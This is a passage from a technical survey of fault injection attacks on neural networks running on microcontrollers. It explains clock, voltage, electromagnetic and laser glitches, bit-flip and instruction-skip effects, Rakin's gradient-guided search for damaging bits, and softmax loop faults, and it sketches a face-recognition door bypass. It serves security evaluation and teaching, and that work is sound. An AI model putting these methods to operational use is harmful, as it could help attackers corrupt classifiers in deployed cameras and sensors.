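# Fault injection against machine learning on embedded devices: practical risk and threat models

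## What is fault injection, and what is there to attack in a model on a small device?

Fault injection means deliberately disturbing a chip so that it stores or computes a wrong value. The disturbance may be a short dip in the supply voltage, an irregular clock pulse, a magnetic pulse from a coil held close to the chip, or a flash of laser light. Cryptographers began studying fault injection in the 1990s, when they found that a calculation error could expose a secret key, and most research since then has focused on smart cards and other security hardware.

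Trained machine learning models are a newer target. Many run on microcontrollers, which are small, low-power chips that each combine a processor, working memory and program storage in one package. *TensorFlow Lite Micro* (David, Duke et al., 2020) cites an industry count of more than 250 billion microcontrollers worldwide. The most familiar models on these chips recognise a wake word such as "OK Google". Others detect failing machinery, identify objects or track human movement.

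### From a trained network to a chip

For example, a developer can build a classifier that sorts photographs of flowers into five kinds from MobileNet, a well-known family of compact neural networks for images. Such a network is a long sequence of multiplications and additions. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, and its activations are the intermediate values it computes from one picture. Developers rarely train a network from scratch. Here, the developer starts with weights already trained on other images and continues the training on 3,670 flower pictures. Pretrained weights help a lot when data are scarce. In *Animal Re-Identification on Microcontrollers*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to recognise individual animals, and pretrained weights raised its retrieval score on one set of images from 11.5 to 30.7.

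Developers train the model on a workstation or server, then convert it to fit the chip. The converter removes the parts needed only for training, merges constant calculations and writes a compact model file. Most microcontrollers have no file system, so, as David and colleagues explain, developers turn this file into an array of numbers in the source code and compile it into the program. Their interpreter, TensorFlow Lite Micro, reads the array at run time and carries out the listed operations in order. Other tools translate the network directly into C code. Either way, the weights end up in the firmware, next to ordinary instructions. With an interpreter, the model data also determine which operations run and where each one finds its weights, so an error in that data could change the course of the computation as well as a number in it.

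The converter usually also quantises the model, which means that it stores the numbers in fewer bits. Training software commonly uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, while the microcontroller version uses 8-bit integers. The usual scheme represents a real number r by an integer q:

r ≈ S × (q − Z)

S is a scale factor and Z an offset. If S is 0.01 and Z is 0, a stored 57 stands for 0.57. TensorFlow Lite Micro can keep a separate scale and offset for each filter of a convolution layer (a layer that slides small filters across the image), and one pair per layer for other operations, according to *Quantization and Deployment of Deep Neural Networks on Microcontrollers* (2021). An 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values, so quantisation loses some precision. The flower classifier's accuracy falls only slightly, from 87.47% to 87.06%, according to Hugging Face's *MobileNet v1*, a page of measurements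 for chips made by STMicroelectronics.

The finished program uses flash memory, which keeps its contents without power, and SRAM, the working memory, which loses them. The Hugging Face page lists the following measurements for each, taken on an STM32H7 microcontroller with colour images of 96 by 96 pixels.

| Content | Memory | Size | How long a value stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Flash | 214.69 KiB | Until someone rewrites the firmware |
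| Code that runs the model | Flash | 68 KiB | Until someone rewrites the firmware |
| Activations, with the input image and the output | SRAM | 66.96 KiB | At most one classification |
| Working data of the runtime software | SRAM | 16.33 KiB | Varies; lost without power |

The image alone takes 27 KiB (96 × 96 × 3 bytes). For each layer, the processor reads weights from flash, combines them with the activations in SRAM and writes new activations, often over ones it no longer needs. After about 30 milliseconds, it has produced five confidence values, one for each kind of flower. A wrong activation can spoil one answer, but a wrong weight stays in place for every later image.

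The proportions of weights, code and activations vary with the chip. *Deep Microcompression* (2026) fits a network onto the ATmega328P, a very small microcontroller, with 16,384 bytes of weights, 10,578 bytes of code and a 1,296-byte workspace for activations. Chen and colleagues had 600 to 700 KB of flash for their animal-recognition model on an Arduino board, and 120 KB of SRAM for activations and temporary data. Their device also stores a gallery of reference descriptions, one or more per known animal, and compares each new sighting against it. An error in the gallery could make the device misidentify a cow even if the network was intact. Some newer chips don't keep everything in a single package. STMicroelectronics' *How to deploy your AI model on STM32N6* puts the program and weights in a separate flash chip on the circuit board, because the STM32N6 has no flash of its own, and keeps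 the activations in internal SRAM. A physical attacker can therefore also target the flash chip and its connections to the STM32N6.

### Why the hardware is within reach

Developers run models on devices such as cameras, instead of sending the data to a data centre, because sending data takes bandwidth and time and the network may be unavailable. Chen and colleagues, for example, designed their classifier for collar tags and field cameras in places with unreliable connections. Microcontrollers are also practical to leave in battery-powered sensors for long periods, since David and colleagues put a typical one at less than a few dollars and a few milliwatts.

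The same choice moves the model out of a locked server room, where a cloud provider's customers can't get near the chips, and onto a device that an attacker may be able to handle. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of machine learning on very constrained devices, gives wearable health monitors and sensors in industrial plants as examples, and lists physical accessibility among the main weaknesses of such devices. The attacker can also be a customer. *Artificial Neural Networks and Fault Injection Attacks* (Tajik and Ganji, 2020) uses the example of a competitor who buys a self-driving car and then has unlimited time with the accelerator inside it.

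### How a disturbance becomes an error

A digital chip works in steps, at the pace of a clock signal. Between two ticks, signals travel through logic gates from one row of flip-flops (cells that each hold one bit) to the next, and the receiving row captures whatever value is there when the tick arrives. The captured value is reliable only if

T ≥ t_out + t_logic + t_setup

Here T is the time between ticks, t_out is the time a flip-flop takes to output its value, t_logic is the delay through the slowest path of gates, and t_setup is how long the new value must be steady before the next tick. Chip designers leave a margin in this inequality, and several kinds of fault injection work by using it up.

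A clock glitch shortens the clock period T for a single cycle. The flip-flops then capture an old or unfinished value, and the program continues with it. Yuce, Schaumont and Witteman (2020), in *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software*, note that the attacker can finely control when the fault occurs but has very little control over where, since the clock reaches the whole chip. The method requires access to an external clock pin, so it is not feasible against a chip that generates its own clock internally.

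A voltage glitch increases t_logic, the other side of the inequality, because gates switch more slowly at a lower supply voltage, until a signal arrives too late. *SoK*, an introductory survey by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), treats clock and voltage glitches as one method because experiments found the same faults from both. According to Breier and Hou (2022) in *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks, Really?*, a voltage disturbance during a memory read may also return the wrong data. The attacker needs a connection to the power supply line, and the disturbance again affects the whole chip.

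Electromagnetic fault injection needs no such connection. The attacker sends a pulse through a small coil just above the chip, and the changing magnetic field induces currents in the circuit beneath. Researchers have not settled how these currents cause faults. They may slow signals so that they arrive after the clock tick, or they may upset the flip-flops as they capture data. Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which both effects could occur together. The disturbance is local but too broad to target a single transistor. It also passes through a standard epoxy package, so the attacker doesn't need to open the chip.

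Laser light acts directly on the transistors. It frees electric charges in the silicon along its path, causing a brief current that can change the state of a gate or a memory cell. This is the most precise of the four methods, and laboratories have used it to change individual bits. Breier and Hou consider it often impractical outside a laboratory because the chip is difficult to prepare. The attacker must remove the package, usually works from the back of the chip and may have to thin the silicon, at the risk of destroying the device.

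Software running on the same hardware can sometimes push a chip beyond its limits too, which matters for whether an attack can be remote.

### What the fault changes, and for how long

Nagpal (2024), in lecture slides from Graz University of Technology, defines a transient fault as one that affects only the current computation and is gone after a reset at the latest. A wrong value in a flip-flop or an activation is a transient fault. A lasting fault, such as a changed bit in flash, survives a reset. Some machine learning programs copy their weights from flash into SRAM when the device starts, and an error in that copy falls between the two types. It disappears at the next restart, but a sensor may run for months without restarting, and every classification during that time uses the wrong weight.

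A fault model describes what a fault changes, so researchers can reason about an attack without simulating the physics. Breier and Hou list six fault models in common use. Three of them matter most for neural networks.

A bit flip turns a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Breier and Hou define it as a fault in a bit the attacker can select, and observe that most fault attacks on neural networks rely on this model. Selecting a bit is trivial in a simulation but hard on a real chip, so when a paper reports a striking result, it is worth checking whether the result depends on this assumption.

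A fault can force a bit to one or to zero, and it changes the bit only if the bit held the other value. An attacker who does not know the stored data therefore cannot be sure that a well-aimed pulse will change anything.

In an instruction skip, the processor behaves as if one instruction of the program were absent. *Formal verification of a software countermeasure against instruction skip attacks* (2014) collects observations of this effect on 8-bit and 32-bit processors, caused by clock, voltage and electromagnetic glitches. Pay-television pirates used it in the early 2000s. Nagpal recounts how broadcasters remotely disabled pirated cards by inserting an endless loop at the start of the program, and how a device called an "unlooper" glitched the card past the jump that closed the loop. In a neural network, a skipped instruction might omit an addition or end a loop too soon.

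The same physical event can have very different effects in software. Yuce and colleagues compare a single flipped bit in two instructions. During an addition, it leaves one wrong bit in the sum. During a load from memory, it can change the address, so the processor fetches an unrelated value that may be wrong in any number of bits. Experimenters therefore have to measure each chip to establish its fault model. Moro, Dehbaoui and colleagues (2014) did this for a 32-bit microcontroller in *Electromagnetic fault injection*, because earlier work had mostly treated electromagnetic pulses as a way to skip instructions, without studying precisely what they did inside the chip.

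### From ciphers to classifiers

The founding result dates from 1997, when Dan Boneh, Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton showed how faults break a common implementation of RSA, a widely used method for digital signatures. RSA has a public modulus N, the product of two secret primes p and q. To save time, many devices compute a signature separately modulo p and modulo q and then combine the halves. Suppose a fault corrupts only the half modulo q. The faulty signature s′ and the correct signature s of the same message still agree modulo p, so their difference is a multiple of p but not of q, and

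gcd(s − s′, N) = p

The greatest common divisor is easy to compute, and p reveals the private key. In the same year, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential fault analysis, which compares correct and faulty outputs of a cipher to narrow down the possible keys. It works against most symmetric ciphers, which use one shared key to encrypt and decrypt. Richter-Brockmann, Sasdrich and Güneysu (2021) warn in *Revisiting Fault Adversary Models* that one successful fault can be enough for a devastating attack.

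A neural network usually tolerates errors better because it spreads its computation over thousands of weights, and a small error in one of them often leaves the final ranking of the answers unchanged. Tajik and Ganji caution against relying on this tolerance. It depends on the network's architecture, size and training, and small networks, the kind that fit on a microcontroller, may lack it. The position of the error also matters. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) cites simulations in which flipping one high-order bit in a weight made a network's output nearly random.

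Faults are harder to detect in the model than in the cipher. A device can check a signature with the public key before releasing it, and a corrupted signature fails the check. The device has no comparable test for a label such as "tulip", because a wrong label has the same form as a right one. The flower classifier also mislabels about one test picture in eight without an attack, so an owner who notices an odd result could reasonably blame the lighting.

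Errors of this kind also occur by accident, when cosmic rays flip bits or when heat and ageing cause faults. Liu and colleagues mention an electronic voting system that counted 4,096 extra votes after a cosmic ray struck it; 4,096 is 2¹², the value of a single bit in a binary counter. Engineers have studied how accidental faults affect neural networks for much longer than they have studied attacks. They can reasonably work with averages, because radiation strikes at random times and places. An attacker may be able to choose when and where to cause a fault, and can try again after a failure. A network that tolerates random errors well on average may still have a few bits on which its behaviour depends. Averages are still a fair guide to the risk from an attacker who cannot aim, since those faults also land more or less at random, though the attacker can make more attempts.

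### The four parts of a threat model

Whether a fault attack is plausible depends on the attacker's goal, access, knowledge and resources, which a threat model describes.

An attacker may want the model to give any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) adds two other goals, recovering the model's parameters and denial of service, but describes the latter as easier to achieve by simpler means, such as cutting the power. Each goal requires a different degree of control. A few badly placed errors may be enough to make a camera unreliable, but making it overlook one specific person and nobody else requires much more control.

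Access covers how close the attacker can get to the device, for how long, and whether they can open it. Yuce and colleagues describe a typical attacker who cannot rewrite the program or look inside the chip, but can control the chip's operating conditions, supply inputs and observe outputs. An attacker who buys an identical device has that kind of access to the copy, but not to the one installed in a substation.

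An attacker may know the network's structure, its weights, the memory layout and when a given layer runs. Some published attacks assume the attacker knows all of the weights, which an owner may have kept secret.

An attacker's resources are equipment, skill and time, including time to practise on a copy of the target. Huckelberry and colleagues assume that their attacker has the tools and capabilities for complex physical attacks. That is reasonable in a survey of what could go wrong, but it leaves open how many people have them.

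## What happens when the stored weights are corrupted?

The damage from a corrupted weight depends first on the weight's number format. A single flipped bit can make a 32-bit floating-point weight extremely large, but an 8-bit integer weight always stays within a fairly narrow range.

### One flipped bit in two formats

A 32-bit floating-point number consists of a sign bit s, eight exponent bits that form a whole number e, and 23 bits for a fraction m between 0 and 1. Its value is

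(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + m)

For the weight 0.5, the stored exponent e is 126, or 01111110 in binary. If a fault flips the top exponent bit, e becomes 254 and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping the lowest fraction bit instead would change the weight by only 0.00000006. The top exponent bit is 0 in every number between −2 and 2, and *The Weight of a Bit* puts typical trained weights between −1 and 1. Almost every weight in a floating-point model can therefore be made far too large by changing that bit from 0 to 1, even if the fault can only force bits to one.

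8-bit integer weights usually use two's complement, where the top bit counts as −128 and the other seven count as 64, 32, 16 and so on down to 1. With a scale factor of 0.01, the chip stores the weight 0.5 as 50. Flipping the top bit subtracts 128 and gives −78, so the weight becomes −0.78, which has the wrong sign but an ordinary size.

A single bit flip can change an 8-bit weight by at most 128 quantisation steps. The converter normally sets the scale so that the largest weight in a layer or filter takes up about 127 steps, which makes the worst error roughly as large as that weight. This limit doesn't apply to the scale factor, which is also a stored number, and an error in the scale factor changes every weight that uses it.

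### How one bad value spreads

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. If one weight is corrupted to 10³⁸, the other inputs hardly affect the sum. Many networks then set negative sums to zero (ReLU), so if the sum is hugely negative, the network loses that neuron, but a huge positive sum passes to every neuron in the next layer that uses it as input and dominates their sums too. Convolution layers reuse the same weight at every position in the image, so one bad weight can spoil a filter's entire output.

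The sums can also become "not a number", or NaN. A 32-bit float cannot exceed about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and the processor records anything larger as infinity. Infinity minus infinity has no defined value, so the processor records it as NaN. Any sum or product that includes a NaN is also NaN. After a few layers, all the confidence values can be NaN, so the program cannot rank them. Some faults create a NaN directly. For example, flipping the top exponent bit of 1.5 sets all its exponent bits to one, a pattern the format reserves for infinity and NaN.

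Integer formats cannot represent infinity or NaN. Quantised networks also typically clip each layer's results to a fixed range, so an oversized sum becomes the largest permitted value before it reaches the next layer.

### One pulse over a memory chip

In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou measured how much the number format matters under a real electromagnetic pulse. They prepared four image classifiers (ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and VGG-11) in 32-bit floats, 16-bit floats, 8-bit integers and 4-bit integers. Each classifier was trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They targeted a 4 MB SRAM chip on a test board, filling it with random data and scanning it at 800 positions to find where a pulse did the most damage. At the worst position, one pulse corrupted about 15% of the bytes.

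For the main experiment, the researchers cut the weights into pieces of up to 4 MB and exposed each piece to a single pulse while it was stored in the chip. They then put each damaged piece into the otherwise intact network and had the network classify 4,096 photographs. This produced 352 damaged networks. The share of wrong bits was similar in every format: 6.0% for 32-bit floats, 6.1% for 16-bit floats, 7.5% for 8-bit integers and 6.2% for 4-bit integers. At these rates, a full 4 MB piece contains at least two million wrong bits.

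The table shows the percentage of photographs each network classified correctly, depending on which part of the network was damaged. Random guessing would score 0.1%.

| Network | Weight format | Undamaged | Damage at the front | Damage in the middle | Damage at the back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 8-bit integer | 68.77 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 6.37 |
| ResNet-34 | 8-bit integer | 72.58 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 53.05 |
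| ResNet-50 | 8-bit integer | 75.24 | 0.15 | 5.20 | 49.10 |
| ResNet-50 | 4-bit integer | 74.68 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 22.19 |
| VGG-11 | 32-bit float | 68.31 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| VGG-11 | 16-bit float | 68.34 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 62.84 |
| VGG-11 | 8-bit integer | 68.19 | 0.15 | 68.14 | 54.13 |
| VGG-11 | 4-bit integer | 68.16 | 0.07 | 65.03 | 20.21 |

Breier, Kučerák and Hou left out the other combinations because accuracy was too low regardless of where the weights were damaged. These include all three ResNets in both floating-point formats, and the two smaller ResNets with 4-bit integers. In 32-bit floats, an average of 1.27% of the weights in a piece became NaN. In one piece of ResNet-18, the weights ranged from −1.04 to 0.76 before the pulse. Afterwards, some had magnitudes above 10³⁸, both positive and negative.

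The 8-bit results are better, but less reassuring than they look. The paper's abstract reports around 70% accuracy for VGG-11, which is higher than the undamaged network's accuracy. The best figure in the table is 68.14%, for damage in the middle, which is practically no loss. Breier, Kučerák and Hou attribute the small loss to one layer of about 98 MB. A 4 MB piece covers only 4% of that layer, so the pulse altered only about 0.6% of its weights. The first few layers are so small that they all fit into the front piece, and every later layer depends on them.

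A microcontroller has too little memory for a 98 MB layer that can tolerate errors. The flower classifier's 215 KiB of weights would fill only about a twentieth of the test chip, so a pulse this broad could reach all of its layers at once. The closest comparison is ResNet-18, the smallest of the four networks, which never scored above 6.37% after a pulse when its weights were 8-bit. Integers are still the safer format, but this experiment gives little reason to expect them to protect a small network from a broad pulse.

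The pattern of errors may also have favoured the integer format. The pulse often left bytes with ones in every position, or in all but the last. In two's complement, which the paper names as the usual notation, these bytes stand for −1 and −2, so the weight ends up close to zero, although the paper says it becomes the largest value an integer format allows. *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) notes that networks generally cope well with losing weights. A chip that fails in a different pattern could do more damage to 8-bit models.

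Breier, Kučerák and Hou ran the damaged networks on a separate desktop graphics card to isolate the effect of the number format, and left a test on a microcontroller to future work. On a complete device, the same pulse might also crash the processor or corrupt the program, and error correction in the memory might repair some of the damage. Their scenario best fits a device that holds its weights in a separate memory chip, where an attacker can reach them before or during start-up. Reloading the weights after a restart would repair the damage, but pulses at the same position corrupted the same addresses after power cycles and over several days. An attacker could therefore learn in advance what a pulse does, at least to that chip.

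### Pulses while the weights load

In a 2025 experiment summarised in *The Weight of a Bit*, Goswami and colleagues stored weights in ferroelectric RAM (FRAM), which keeps its contents without power, and used electromagnetic pulses to corrupt the weights while the device loaded the model. The networks were 8-bit versions of MobileNet, ResNet and EfficientNet, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Lightweight models lost up to 40% of their accuracy, and larger ones lost less.

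*Investigation of Security Vulnerabilities in Emerging Compute Architectures*, a doctoral thesis from the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, appears to describe the same work and attributes the loss to pulses at specific regions of the chip. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026) reports that the loss reached 40% when the faults hit sensitive layers. The figure is therefore a worst case that requires the attacker to find the right place and moment. Even then, a classifier that starts at 90% accuracy and loses 40 percentage points still labels half of its pictures correctly.

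This experiment is closer to conditions on a real small device than the SRAM test, because the models already used 8-bit weights and the pulse struck as the hardware loaded them. It also supports the doubt about small networks, since the lightweight models were affected most. A restart would repair an error in the working copy of the weights, but not one in the FRAM.

### The search for the most damaging bits

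A pulse that changes two million bits needs little targeting. Rakin, He and Fan (2019) asked in *Bit-Flip Attack* how few flips could ruin a network if the attacker chose which bits to flip. Earlier work had mostly attacked floating-point models, which they considered too easy a target. In their simulation, flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight was enough to make ResNet-18 useless. They therefore studied integer weights, where a random flip usually does little.

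Their search uses the same mathematics as training. A network's loss L measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and training adjusts the weights to reduce L. The search instead looks for the bits that increase L the most. An 8-bit weight w with scale S is

w = S × (−128·b₇ + 64·b₆ + 32·b₅ + … + b₀)

where each b is a bit. The chain rule then gives an estimate of how strongly the loss responds to a lower bit bᵢ:

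∂L/∂bᵢ = 2ⁱ × S × ∂L/∂w

The factor is −128 for the top bit and 2ⁱ for the others. A high bit in a weight that strongly affects the loss therefore ranks near the top of the list. The direction of the flip also matters, because a bit that is already 1 can only change to 0, which might improve the network.

The estimate is approximate, so the search also tests the flips. In each layer, it flips the highest-ranked bit, measures the new loss and restores the bit. It then reapplies the flip that raised the loss most and repeats the process on the altered network. An attacker needs the weights and a small batch of input images, but not the correct labels.

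Rakin and colleagues reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the level of guessing, by flipping 13 chosen bits out of 93 million. Flipping a hundred random bits lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The number of chosen flips needed varied with the network and with the pictures used in the search for them. Across five searches, it took 7 to 17 flips to bring a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 close to guessing, and 8 to 31 for a 32-layer version.

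Rakin and colleagues changed the bits in software and did not test whether a physical fault could flip the same bits. Real hardware limits which bits an attacker can flip. *DeepHammer* (2020) combined the search with Rowhammer, a technique that flips bits in a computer's main memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. Its search has to skip any damaging bit that the memory under attack cannot flip in the required direction. Rakin's 13 flips are therefore a lower limit for an unusually capable attacker, and a real attack may need more.

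### Forcing single bits with a laser

A laser can come close to the control that the search assumes. In *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models*, Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues (2021) tested a 32-bit microcontroller with its package opened at the back. They fired the laser while their program read a 32-bit word from flash. By moving the laser spot, they could choose which bit of the word to force to one, but they could not force bits to zero. A second spot let them change two bits at once, although they note that such equipment is uncommon. Even in this controlled test, leftover plastic from the package blocked the beam at some positions.

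That experiment used a test program that loaded known words, not a neural network. In 2022 slides titled *Laser Fault Injection against Embedded Neural Network Model*, Dumont and colleagues showed that forcing one bit to 1 changed a floating-point weight from 2.0 to 512 just before a multiplication. The change multiplies the weight by 2⁸, as expected when the exponent bit worth 8 is set.

In *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection*, Dumont, Hector and colleagues (2023) then attacked complete networks with 8-bit weights on a microcontroller. One network recognised handwritten digits and had 620 weights, or 4,960 bits. The chip reads four weights in each 32-bit word, and a laser spot in a fixed position affects the same bit of every word. A single spot could therefore reach only a quarter of the weights during one classification.

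They first fired the laser at every weight in turn. The largest drop in accuracy, 65.5%, came with 25 forced bits. In a few positions, the faults slightly improved the network.

For the guided version, they adapted Rakin's search to what their laser could do. The search considered only bits that were zero and that a single laser position could reach, with a limit of 20 faults. The laser then fired only when the chip read one of the 20 selected weights. Forcing five bits reduced accuracy from 92% to 39%, forcing ten reduced it to 25%, and further faults made no difference. The measurements closely matched the simulation, which is perhaps the most useful result because an evaluator can estimate a network's weakness in software before using a laser.

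Dumont and colleagues present the method as a tool for security testing, and the conditions suit a test laboratory. They had opened the chip, knew every weight and had a trigger signal that marked the right moment. They also had to learn how the flash memory was laid out. They think this layout limits the method more than network size does, and they would have to work it out again for other microcontrollers. The digit classifier is also far smaller than the flower classifier, so five bits made up 0.1% of the model.

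The laser changed the value that the processor received during a read but left the contents of the flash intact, so the next undisturbed read returned the correct weight. An attacker would therefore have to repeat the faults at every classification, with the opened chip still under the laser. If the program copies its weights to SRAM at start-up, however, one well-timed fault could corrupt the copy. A later check of the flash would find no errors.

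### Random damage and chosen bits imply different attackers

One electromagnetic pulse over an 8-bit piece of ResNet-18 changed about 2.5 million bits, compared with the 13 that Rakin and colleagues chose. Either attack could reduce the network to guessing. An attacker using a pulse has to get a coil close to the memory and find a sensitive position, but doesn't need to know anything about the model. Flipping 13 chosen bits requires the weights, a map of the memory and equipment that can hit each one.

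How much an attacker gains by choosing which bits to flip depends on the number format. In a 32-bit float, one bit in 32 is the top exponent bit, so about 22 random flips give an even chance of hitting at least one. Random flips can therefore damage a floating-point model as badly as carefully chosen flips damage a large 8-bit one. *Terminal Brain Damage* supports this. Most of the 19 image classifiers it examined had at least one parameter in which flipping a specific bit reduced accuracy by over 90%. An attacker using Rowhammer with no knowledge of the model could still cause accuracy drops of up to 99% with single flips.

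The damage also differs in how useful it is to an attacker. If a classifier is reduced to guessing, its owner will probably notice and may restart or replace the device. Rakin's search for which bits to flip has the same problem, because it aims for the largest overall error. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer needs a different search, for bits that change that answer without changing the others.

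## What happens when the computation is disturbed while it runs?

A model can give a wrong answer even if every stored weight is correct. The flower classifier needs about 30 milliseconds for a picture, during which the processor executes millions of instructions. A fault in one of them may change a single number or which instructions the processor executes next. Such errors are usually transient, so an attacker has to cause them again for every picture they want to affect.

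### How one skipped instruction changes a network

Most of this research relies on instruction skips, which can do a lot of damage. For example, a program processes a convolution layer's K filters in a loop. After each filter, it adds one to a counter, compares the counter with K and jumps back to the start of the loop if any filters remain. If the processor skips that jump after filter j, the program moves on without computing filters j + 1 to K, and the memory for their results keeps whatever it held before.

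A skip can also affect a single neuron, which computes

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

from its inputs x, its weights w and a constant b, the bias. If the processor skips the addition of b, the neuron loses its bias. If it skips the instruction that fetches b, it may add a number left over from an earlier step, which can be far larger. The function f is the activation function. If f is ReLU, one skip can make the program set a positive sum to zero as well as a negative one, which switches the neuron off. Another can let a negative sum through.

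Breier, Hou and colleagues (2018), in *DeepLaser*, were, to their knowledge, the first to cause such faults in a neural network on a real chip. They fired a laser at an opened 8-bit microcontroller while it ran a tiny network with 12 neurons between input and output. With ReLU, a faulty neuron always produced zero. With another common activation function, the sigmoid, the fault removed a minus sign:

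1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) became 1 / (1 + eˣ), which equals 1 − 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

An output of 0.9 therefore became 0.1.

The laser experiments covered only individual functions, and Breier and colleagues simulated the effect on useful networks. To make their digit classifiers err more than half of the time, they had to disturb at least half of the neurons in the last hidden layer, or three quarters with ReLU. For a layer of 80 neurons, that means 40 to 60 accurate laser shots during one classification.

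### A clothing classifier with one fault per picture

Five years later, Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks* that a single fault could be enough if it hit a more important operation. They used a microcontroller with a Cortex-M4, a common 32-bit processor, to run a network that sorts small grey pictures of clothes into ten classes. The network has 70,914 parameters, in two convolution layers with 32 and 48 filters followed by layers of 24 and 10 neurons. An open-source library converted it to 8-bit integers, and rounding and overflow in the library reduced its accuracy somewhat. The researchers tested with the 100 pictures on which the converted network did worst, at 77% correct.

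The researchers first ran a simple program on the chip to find the places where a pulse made the processor skip an instruction. For the electromagnetic coil, these places covered about 0.1% of the chip's surface. The device also sent a trigger signal, so they could time each pulse to hit a chosen instruction. They had full access to the program code, which an outside attacker may not have.

In simulations with five sets of pictures, the network still classified 75% to 82% of them correctly when the first convolution loop ended early, at the 17th of its 32 filters. Gaine and colleagues suggest that the first filters capture most of the useful features, since trained networks often have more filters than they need. Accuracy fell as the loop ended earlier, reaching the 10% expected from guessing when it stopped at the first filter. Electromagnetic pulses gave almost the same results as the simulation,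 except at two points in the loop where they sometimes crashed the board.

When the loop stopped at the first few filters, the network repeated its answer for the previous picture, because the old activations were still in SRAM and the later layers processed them as if they came from the new picture. Gaine and colleagues describe how an attacker might use this at a door with face recognition by stepping up to the camera right after an authorised person. This attack requires the old activations to remain in memory, which they would not if the software reused that memory for later layers or cleared it between pictures.

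In the second experiment, the fault replaced one neuron's bias with a much larger number. In the third, the fault disabled ReLU in the same 24-neuron layer, so negative sums passed through. The table shows the percentage of pictures the network still classified correctly.

| Fault | Simulation | Laser | Electromagnetic pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 77 | 77 |
| Wrong bias, first neuron | 38 | 37 | 40 |
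| Wrong bias, second neuron | 26 | 26 | 37 |
| Wrong bias, third neuron | 40 | 41 | 56 |
| Wrong bias, fourth neuron | 28 | 28 | 35 |
| ReLU disabled | 74 | 74 | 61 |

A wrong bias also pushes the answers towards particular classes. The score of each class c contains a term v_c × a, where a is the neuron's output and v_c is the weight that connects it to that class. If a is very large for every picture, the class with the largest v_c tends to win. With a wrong bias in the first neuron, the network answered "T-shirt" for about 50 of the 100 pictures. Gaine and colleagues conclude that an attacker can easily force a prediction this way. The results support a weaker claim, because about half of the pictures still received other labels and the attacker can choose only among the classes that the neurons' weights favour.

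The same kind of fault can have a different effect in other software. A library from the processor designer ARM turns the convolution into a matrix multiplication. In a simulation with this library, skipping one instruction in the first layer made the network label 98 of 100 pictures "T-shirt". An evaluator who has tested a network with one library therefore can't assume the result holds for another.

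### Why softmax faults favour one class

The last step of many classifiers is the softmax function, which turns the scores y of J classes into confidence values that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(yᵢ) / (exp(y₀) + exp(y₁) + … + exp(y_{J−1}))

A typical program starts by setting all J outputs to zero. A first loop computes the exponential of each score, stores it as the output for that class and adds it to a running total. A second loop divides every output by the total.

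If a fault ends the first loop after class 0, the output for class 0 and the total are both exp(y₀), so the division gives exactly 1. All other outputs are still zero, so the device reports class 0 with full confidence for any picture, even if y₀ was the lowest score. If the loop ends after class 3, the device reports whichever of classes 0 to 3 has the highest score and can't report the others. Which classes benefit depends on the order in which the developer listed them.

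Breier and colleagues' laser attack on softmax produced only missing or invalid outputs. Fukuda, Yoshida and Fujino (2022), in *Fault Injection Attacks Utilizing Waveform Pattern Matching against Neural Networks*, attacked softmax successfully with a clock glitch on an 8-bit microcontroller. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clock Glitch Fault Attacks on Deep Neural Networks and Their Countermeasures*, repeated the attack on a Cortex-M4. In both experiments, the equipment timed the glitch from the chip's power consumption, so the device didn't have to send a trigger signal. The researchers still needed control over the chip's clock.

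If every picture lands in class 0, the only correct answers are for pictures that really belong there. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so accuracy should fall to 10%. Lee and colleagues measured almost exactly that for three image classifiers:

| Network | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionNet | 91.66 | 10.61 |
| ResNet | 88.38 | 10.92 |
| VGGNet | 93.30 | 10.00 |

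A simpler network's accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 95.88% to 16.09%, although the paper also reports 1,069 correct answers in 10,000 attempts, which would be 10.69%. By either figure, the attack worked on most pictures.

This attack doesn't get harder as the network grows, because softmax handles only the final scores. By contrast, the attack on hidden neurons in *DeepLaser* required more faults for a larger layer.

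Models with only two classes often end in a sigmoid instead. Lee and colleagues removed the minus sign from the sigmoid, as in the 2018 laser experiment, and this time the fault reversed the final answer. A cat-and-dog classifier's accuracy fell from 96.25% to 1.10%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the drops are larger than a reversal can explain. VGGNet got 9.55% of these pictures wrong without an attack, so a perfect reversal would leave it with 9.55% accuracy, but the paper reports only 1.75%. Crashes may account for part of the gap.

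### A commercial accelerator as a black box

The microcontroller experiments all relied on program code that the researchers could read. A commercial accelerator is harder to target. The Intel Neural Compute Stick 2 is a USB device with a chip that runs neural networks, and Intel has not published the chip's internal layout. *Practical Electromagnetic Fault Injection on Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (Bhasin, Jap and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on the stick with a low-cost pulse generator. The team had trained the network, a small one for handwritten digits, but did not know how the stick carried out the computation. They removed the plastic case and left the chip's package closed.

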